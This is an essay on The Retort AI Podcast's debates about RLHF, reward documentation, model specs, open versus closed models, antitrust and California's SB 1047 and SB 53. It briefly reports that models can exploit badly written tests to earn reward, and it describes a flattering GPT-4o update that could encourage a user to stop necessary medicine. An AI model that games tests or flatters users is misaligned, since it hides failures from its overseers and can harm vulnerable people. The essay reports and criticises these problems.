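In mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model without using human preferences, because a program can check whether its answer is correct or its code passes the tests. Most doubts about measuring and merging preferences don't apply there, though models can still exploit badly written tests and somebody still chooses which problems to include. Those doubts remain for tone, politics, and when a model should refuse a request.

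### Feedback, trust and the Model Spec

Lambert and Gilbert extended the critique beyond the reward model in the podcast episode *Cybernetics, Feedback, and Reinventionism in CS* (8 December 2023). They discussed where the scientific idea of feedback came from and linked it to RLHF and their own earlier research. Cybernetics, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s, is the study of control through feedback in machines and living things. A thermostat, the usual example, measures the temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off.

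People's tastes can change as they use a system that is learning from them. The hosts had made this point about recommendation systems before ChatGPT existed. Gilbert, Dean, Lambert and colleagues (2022) observed in the white paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that a system can be optimal for its designers' specified goal and still miss what people use it for. YouTube reached its goal of a billion hours of viewing a day while critics accused it of recommending disturbing children's videos and radicalising viewers. Similarly, chatbot users may get used to flattery and then reward more of it.

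The chapter list for the 22 March 2024 episode of The Retort AI Podcast includes a shift "from performance to trust" in evaluating AI and about eight minutes on accreditation, and the notes mention reward model benchmarks. In accreditation, a recognised body confirms that a laboratory or university is competent to do its job. This would give people a reason to trust those who decided which answers were better, which a benchmark score does not. The 2022 white paper had already proposed that designers of safety-critical algorithms should become more like civil engineers, with credentials that public authorities certify.

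OpenAI gave the hosts new material for the argument that May, when it published its Model Spec, a statement of how its models are meant to behave. The document set out broad objectives, firm rules and default behaviours, with a chain of command that put OpenAI's rules above a software developer's instructions, and the developer's instructions above the user's. The hosts discussed it on 17 May, in chapters that included "The Unintelligibility of 'Benefiting Humanity'", and spent another 11 minutes on 31 May on "The Problem with OpenAI Model Spec".

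The first of those titles fits the doubts raised in the 2023 paper, because "benefiting humanity" requires merging preferences on the largest possible scale. But the spec also set out decisions that people can read and dispute, which preference data cannot do. For example, a spec can direct the model to present both views where 60 people want one answer and 40 want another. A score of 0.41 doesn't show how that disagreement was handled.

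### Comparing the documents

The hosts concluded from Reflection 70B that publishing outcomes is not enough, and the same applies to chatbot behavior. Two chatbots might both decline to give an opinion on abortion, one because its developer told workers to reject opinionated answers, and the other because its workers, given no such instruction, happened to split evenly. The chatbots may well behave differently on the next question, and explaining why would require knowing how each was trained.

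Car buyers can rely on crash tests without visiting the factory because most serious crashes fall into a few familiar types. Conversations with a model vary far more, so testers will miss more problems, and knowing how the model was trained helps them decide where to look.

The hosts already had a proposal for documenting the process, the Reward Report described in the 2022 white paper. A system's designers would keep the report up to date, recording what feedback they used, which performance measures they considered, and why they thought these appropriate. Gilbert and colleagues argued that the main risks of reinforcement learning come from how designers specify the task, so checking only a system's outputs would be too late. They wanted to let outside auditors examine the reports and let people contest design choices in court.

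Companies have favoured statements of intent. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, which it also uses in training. The constitution is much longer than OpenAI's original spec. It gives reasons for the values it describes and relies more on judgement than on rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions.

| Document | Main content | Main readers | Who can demand a change |
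|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Report (proposed 2022) | Design choices and the reasons for them | Regulators, standards bodies, civil society | Outside parties, through audits and courts |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (2024) | Objectives, rules and defaults | OpenAI's staff and data workers, the public | OpenAI decides |
| Claude's constitution (2026) | Values, priorities and the reasons for them | Claude, the public | Anthropic decides |

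The constitution partly meets the 2023 paper's recommendations by showing users which values the developer intends. A Reward Report would add who judged the answers, what instructions they had, how often they disagreed and how the developer handled the disagreement. Without that information, a reader who notices Claude departing from its constitution cannot tell whether the text, the data or the training caused the departure.

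Reward Reports suit systems whose objective fits in a sentence, such as a video app designed to maximise viewing time. They work less well for a reward model with billions of parameters, because nobody writes down its contents. A report could describe how the model was made but not fully what it rewards. The two kinds of document work best together, since an auditor needs a stated aim to compare the process with.

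### Alignment as a public-health problem

The hosts tried a different way of framing AI risk in their 12 April 2024 episode, which has a short chapter called "Rethinking AI risk as public health problems". They returned to what they called an old idea on 28 June in *AI, feedback, and population public health*. That episode covered sanitation, mental health and the alignment of AI with "diverse societal values". Its links included two pieces on Scale AI, a company that sells human-made training data.

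On the public-health view, harm depends on the model, the people who use it and the institutions around them. Nineteenth-century cities reduced cholera mainly by building sewers and supplying clean water, which protected people whether or not they understood the disease. "AI safety is not a model property", an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that was included in the April links, makes a similar case. A request for a persuasive email often contains nothing to show whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so much of the defence has to come from email filters and other protections outside the model.

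Suppose a model like the flattering version of GPT-4o seriously harms one user in 10,000, perhaps by encouraging them to stop taking necessary medicine. A trial with 1,000 users would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no cases, but among 100 million users there would be 10,000. Workers comparing single answers would also miss the problem, since most of them would find the flattering answer pleasant. The same answer is also less dangerous to a patient who sees a doctor next week than to one who has nobody else to ask.

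The public-health view suggests that developers could monitor harm after release, give doctors a way to report cases, and take extra care with the users most at risk. Better preference data would not provide these measures. The public-health view also explains why a model that nearly every individual rater likes can be bad for a population.

The analogy breaks down because people disagree about what counts as harm from AI. Almost nobody wants cholera, but many people were so attached to GPT-4o that when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, their protests led the company to restore it for paying customers. A health authority for AI would have to decide whether that attachment was a symptom or a legitimate preference. It would face the same disagreements that a reward model averages out.

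Control over the source also differs, because OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update from every user at once and no health ministry can do that with a virus. OpenAI could do so only because GPT-4o was a closed model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it. The hosts discussed this "one-way door" in the April episode, in the chapter after the one on public health.

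## Open models, company power and public control

Nobody outside OpenAI had a vote on its flattering update or on the decision to withdraw it from everyone at once. Lambert and Gilbert had already argued about who should make such decisions in an episode on 6 October 2023, where they presented a choice between open, closed and democratic AI. The French company Mistral had just released a model with 7 billion parameters by posting a download link on Twitter. The model's licence allowed almost any use, and critics objected that Mistral had done too little to make it safe.

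### Access without a vote

Lambert was surprised that he and Gilbert had never discussed whether developers should open their language models. Gilbert was "inclined to say no", because he couldn't see what it would achieve. Closed models set the pace, and he doubted that releasing a slightly more open model every three months would change that. He compared this to a late game of Monopoly, where a player can keep going round the board to collect $200 but will pay more than that in rent, because other people own most of the squares.

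Lambert answered that open models have practical benefits. Anyone with the weights can test a model without negotiating with its owner, which matters to small non-profit groups. Outsiders also bring skills that the companies lack. Lambert thought the companies employed too few social scientists. If the training data is public too, researchers can trace a bias to the texts that caused it. He conceded that many supporters of open models were libertarians who just wanted to run their own models.

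Gilbert accepted that transparency helps. He also disliked the precedent OpenAI had set in 2019, when it restricted access to GPT-2 on safety grounds and answered to nobody for the decision. But he didn't think access amounted to democracy: "Democracy is a question of who decides, and in what ways." People who downloaded Mistral's model could alter their own copies, but they had no say in what Mistral built next. A job applicant gains even less from the release if an employer uses such a model to help reject their application.

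Gilbert went further and called many open-source arguments anti-democratic, because they leave each user to judge a model alone when a majority could agree on common standards. This argument is less convincing, because legislators can set standards for public models as easily as for private ones, and inspectors can check public models more easily. A better argument would have been that no later majority can reverse a developer's decision to release a model's weights.

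Gilbert proposed treating language models as infrastructure. He disliked the terms "foundation model" and "frontier model" because they suggest that researchers are uncovering something natural, whereas people build infrastructure and could have built it differently. Good infrastructure, he said, has known users and standards, and somebody can verify that it meets those standards. Lambert thought Amazon's cloud service was a closer comparison than a public road, and Gilbert agreed that some models could stay private. As an example of what was missing, Gilbert cited New York City's school system, which banned ChatGPT and then completely reversed its position. The school system had no settled way to judge what the tool was for, and having a copy of the model's weights would not have given it one.

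By the end, Lambert and Gilbert agreed that companies misuse "democratising" to mean selling to more people. Lambert still thought transparency was the most useful thing to fight for in an imperfect situation. Gilbert wanted open source to be a strategy with a stated goal.

### OLMo and Llama 3

The hosts discussed Ai2's OLMo on 2 February 2024 and Meta's Llama 3 on 26 April 2024. The two models show how broadly the term "open" can be applied.

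| Model | Weights | Training data and code | Terms of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | Private | Private | Anthropic's terms of service |
| Llama 3 | Public | Private | Meta's own licence, with restrictions |
| Mistral 7B | Public | Private | Standard open-source licence |
| OLMo | Public | Public | Standard open-source licence |

Ai2 published OLMo with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. TWIML AI's *OLMo* (2024), an interview with Akshita Bhagia of Ai2, also covers Dolma, the project's collection of three trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. If OLMo repeats a false claim, researchers can search the training text for its source, which they can't do with Llama 3.

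Training the larger Llama 3 model took about 60 times as much computation as training the larger OLMo model. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. That comes to about 10²³ operations for the OLMo model, with 7 billion parameters and about 2.5 trillion tokens, and about 6 × 10²⁴ for the Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. In their notes on Llama 3, the podcast's hosts asked whether chief executives were "doing anything other than buying compute".

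Meta could give such an expensive model away because it earns its money elsewhere. In his Harvard lecture, Lambert describes this as commoditising a complement, which means lowering the price of something customers need alongside the product a company sells. Meta's motive lasts only as long as giving models away helps its business. A non-profit laboratory has a steadier reason to publish, but much less computing power.

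### The argument over Claude 3

The hosts disagreed about money and power most directly on 8 March 2024, after Anthropic released Claude 3. The episode's automatic transcript swaps the speaker labels for a few lines, but who held which view is clear from their replies.

Lambert was excited about Claude 3, which he thought at least matched GPT-4. He noted that Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI because they feared a race, were now speeding one up. Gilbert compared the excitement to the rush to copy HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906. Navies as far away as Brazil's acquired similar ships, but submarines and aircraft carriers came to matter more. He also believed, wrongly, that no dreadnought had ever fought; dozens did at Jutland in 1916. Lambert replied that progress this fast rarely stops overnight, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 show that he was right.

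Gilbert's main concern was who would benefit. On The Retort AI Podcast, he said that a small circle of companies could siphon off most of the value from language models, and he questioned whether they were creating value or only transferring it. He compared them to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, which supplies a lot of oil at prices that reflect its own power. Lambert answered that companies can both create value and concentrate power. He rejected the word "monopoly" because he counted three leaders, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, but he still called the result "an immense concentration of power".

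Lambert was right to separate the question of whether users benefit from the question of whether companies face competition. A programmer who saves several hours a month with a $20 subscription is better off, even if Anthropic has few rivals. Gilbert's more serious point was that high costs keep new rivals out, so existing companies can keep most of the later gains.

Lambert, who builds open models, asked whether they could survive those costs. He thought the money was available in principle, because a government could recreate the leading models within a few years with about 0.1 per cent of the US federal budget, or $6 billion on his figures. He was less sure that supporters of openness could coordinate well enough to do it, because they had so many different aims. Gilbert shared this doubt and added that skilled people mattered more than most observers realised. OpenAI's staff had shown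 this in November 2023, when their threat to resign helped bring back Sam Altman as chief executive.

Gilbert wanted open source to become "more political" and to work on spreading the gains. He said he would keep discounting each new model unless it did.

Later experience supports his point about people. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) agrees "completely" with the chip analyst Dylan Patel that America lacks a leading open model more for lack of talent than of money, because most of the best researchers work at a few large laboratories. Cost is still an obstacle. At Cornell in November 2026, Lambert said the later stages of training were becoming as hard to afford as the first stage had been in early 2023.

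### The one-way door

On 12 April 2024 the hosts described releasing model weights as a "one-way door", a phrase Amazon's Jeff Bezos had popularised for decisions that a company can't undo. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later, which favours waiting whenever the danger is uncertain.

The case for delaying a release is weaker if somebody else is about to release an equally capable model. In their notes for The Retort AI Podcast, the hosts wrote that such models were coming and getting cheaper, and that people should think about "risks and infrastructure more than open vs. closed". On this view, a company that withholds its weights mainly gains time. Six months could be valuable if software firms use them to repair security flaws, but nearly worthless if nobody uses them. Closed weights can also leak, as happened with a model that Mistral had not meant to publish,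 which the February episode on OLMo covered.

The case for delay has since become stronger. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) and Florian Brand ask whether they had been wrong about open-weight models and cybersecurity. Three weeks later, Lambert wrote that no popular Chinese open-weight model had yet driven a major hack, but that this was "a matter of when, not if". He still opposed broad restrictions, which he expected to concentrate power and reduce safety research.

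### Silicon Valley, New York and Washington

The episode *Three pillars of AI power* (10 May 2024) discussed what gives Silicon Valley its power over AI and what New York and Washington could do about it. Silicon Valley builds the models and decides when to release them, so the other two usually have to react.

The hosts associated New York with narrative and discussed it for nearly ten minutes. The city's publishers influence what the public thinks of AI and own text that developers want. The New York Times used both kinds of power when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training on its articles. Newspapers can embarrass AI companies or win damages from them, but they have no authority to regulate them.

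The federal government can write rules, break up companies and pay for alternatives, but officials often need the companies' own experts to explain what they are regulating. The hosts first discussed the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme to give researchers computing power that universities can't afford. It was the closest existing programme to the public spending Lambert had imagined in March, though far smaller.

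More than 11 minutes of the episode were about antitrust and Amazon. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, had made her name with a 2017 article, "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox". She argued that American regulators focused too narrowly on consumer prices, and so missed how Amazon gained power by keeping prices low and owning the marketplace its competitors relied on. Gilbert had cited her in October 2023 to support treating large platforms as infrastructure. Her argument also fits AI, where chatbots are cheap and a few companies own the computing that their rivals rent. Lambert had said in the Claude 3 episode that big technology companies were buying stakes in AI laboratories because regulators made takeovers difficult.

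By 19 July the hosts had a chapter called "Antitrust: The Essential Tool for Governing AI". In the notes they also drew a needed distinction between antitrust's intention and its implementation. Antitrust is a good remedy for high prices and blocked competitors but a poor one for dangerous models, because breaking up a company creates more decision-makers without giving the public a vote, and several smaller laboratories might race harder than one large one. Antitrust law can even discourage rivals from agreeing to slow down.

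The May episode ended with a discussion of energy, which gives governments a different kind of leverage. A company can copy weights in minutes, but it needs permits, land and grid connections for a data centre, and local officials can refuse them. In their review of 2024, the hosts expected building power supplies for AI to have "very real long-term impacts". A town that accepts a new gas plant may have it for forty years, long after the models it was built to power are obsolete.

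### California's attempt

California's bill SB 1047, by the state senator Scott Wiener, came closest to letting elected representatives decide. The hosts discussed it for nearly 14 minutes in the episode of 31 May 2024. The episode notes refer to "California's 'anti open source' 1047 bill", and the inner quotation marks leave the hosts' own opinion uncertain. The hosts returned to the bill on 19 July, along with thresholds based on training computation.

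In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down. The state's attorney general could have sued over failures that led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a cyberattack.

The threshold let developers calculate in advance whether the law applied to them. It would have exempted small laboratories, since the bigger Llama 3 used about a sixteenth of the threshold amount of computation and OLMo about a thousandth. But computation is only a rough guide to danger. Better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold exempts increasingly capable models over time.

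Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill, defended it as modest in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises on careers and global problems. The best argument for the bill is that a disaster would hurt people who had never agreed to the risk. The leading companies had already promised to test for dangerous abilities, and a law would hold them to that promise when a competitor was about to release a model first. Testing costs little compared with a $100 million training run.

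Opponents worried most about liability. Dean Ball, a policy researcher whose newsletter the hosts had linked to in May, argued this point against Calvin in The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*. Developers of open-weight models have particular reason to worry, because they can't control what others do with their models, and a court might judge their precautions with hindsight. Wiener told Lawfare that he had shown "a real willingness" to make significant changes, and lawmakers did limit the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. After that change, the supporters had the better argument about open models, because the remaining duty was mainly to take care before release, while care could still make a difference.

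The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, though smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024) discussed the veto that week, with Ball on the panel.

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's successor bill, SB 53. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. The law has no shutdown rule and does not require audits. The frameworks show Californians how much risk a company considers acceptable, but the company still sets that limit.

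### Hortus AI

Gilbert's own attempt at local accountability was Hortus AI, the company he presented in the last episode, on 18 February 2025. According to the show notes, he argued that something was missing from AI development and discussed how models could fit more healthily into everyday life. The notes also link to a white paper, "A Sustainable Path for AI Development", on the website of New America, a Washington think tank. *Hortus* is Latin for garden, and in October 2023 Gilbert had spoken of planting seeds for a different politics of AI because the positions available in the existing one "kind of just suck".

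Local accountability suits Gilbert's example of the New York schools. A school district knows its pupils and could decide what a model should do for them, how to test it and when to stop using it. It would be hard to make national rules so specific. But a district that rents a closed model has little power over the company that trains it, and the company may change the model during the school year. With an open-weight model, the district could keep the version it had tested. Gilbert's approach would then depend on the kind of release he had doubts about.

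### Open models in 2026

Lambert opened his Harvard lecture of 22 October 2026 by asking who should control AI and whether anyone can control an open platform. He lists four reasons people support open models: commercial interest, scientific progress, fear of concentrated power, and freedom. His own reason is scientific progress. The fear of concentrated power is close to Gilbert's concern in the Claude 3 episode, but it is an argument for having more people in control, and Gilbert also wanted the public to have a say.

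Many developers now release weights but keep some control by contract. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3, requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to the model once their revenue passes $20 million. Google's licence for its first three generations of Gemma allowed Google to restrict use remotely. Developers cannot recall weights once they are released, but these terms give them some recourse against businesses that fear a lawsuit. The terms would not stop a criminal, and Lambert notes that many have never been tested in court.

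American open models also lost their most powerful patron when Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia. Huang had funded them heavily, and Nvidia has a business reason to continue, because if a few large laboratories dominate AI, they can design their own chips and stop buying Nvidia's. But Lambert expects much of the funding to end while the company deals with more urgent problems. He also thinks a shortage of chips is delaying the main long-term benefit of open models, which is cheap intelligence from many competing suppliers. Anyone can download the weights for free, but running a large model requires computing capacity that Anthropic and OpenAI are buying up.

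On 1 December Amazon unexpectedly released Ergo, a model with about a trillion parameters that Lambert calls the best American open-weight model in a while. It scores about 38 on an index by Artificial Analysis, compared with the low 40s for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo's licence includes a revenue share and rules on acceptable use, so Amazon keeps some control. Developers still release fully open models, such as Ai2's Olmo 3 in November 2025, but the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In July 2026 the programmer Willison (2026) described Kimi K3 as "toe-to-toe" with the best closed models.

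China's lead in open models worries some American buyers. According to Lambert, Amazon's chief executive said on an earnings call that customers wanted a good open model they could control and feared long-term dependence on China. Lambert's biggest near-term worry is that American lawmakers will respond to safety fears with badly designed restrictions on open models. He sees a truly leading open-model developer in the United States as the only lasting solution.

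A company that runs a Chinese model on its own computers depends on China only loosely, because it need not send any data there and the developer can't switch the model off. Hidden flaws are a more serious concern, because the weights alone don't reveal what the developer trained the model on. An American open-weight model with private training data would have the same problem, although American courts would have jurisdiction over its developer. A company can keep using a model it has already downloaded, but it still depends on the developer to publish new ones.
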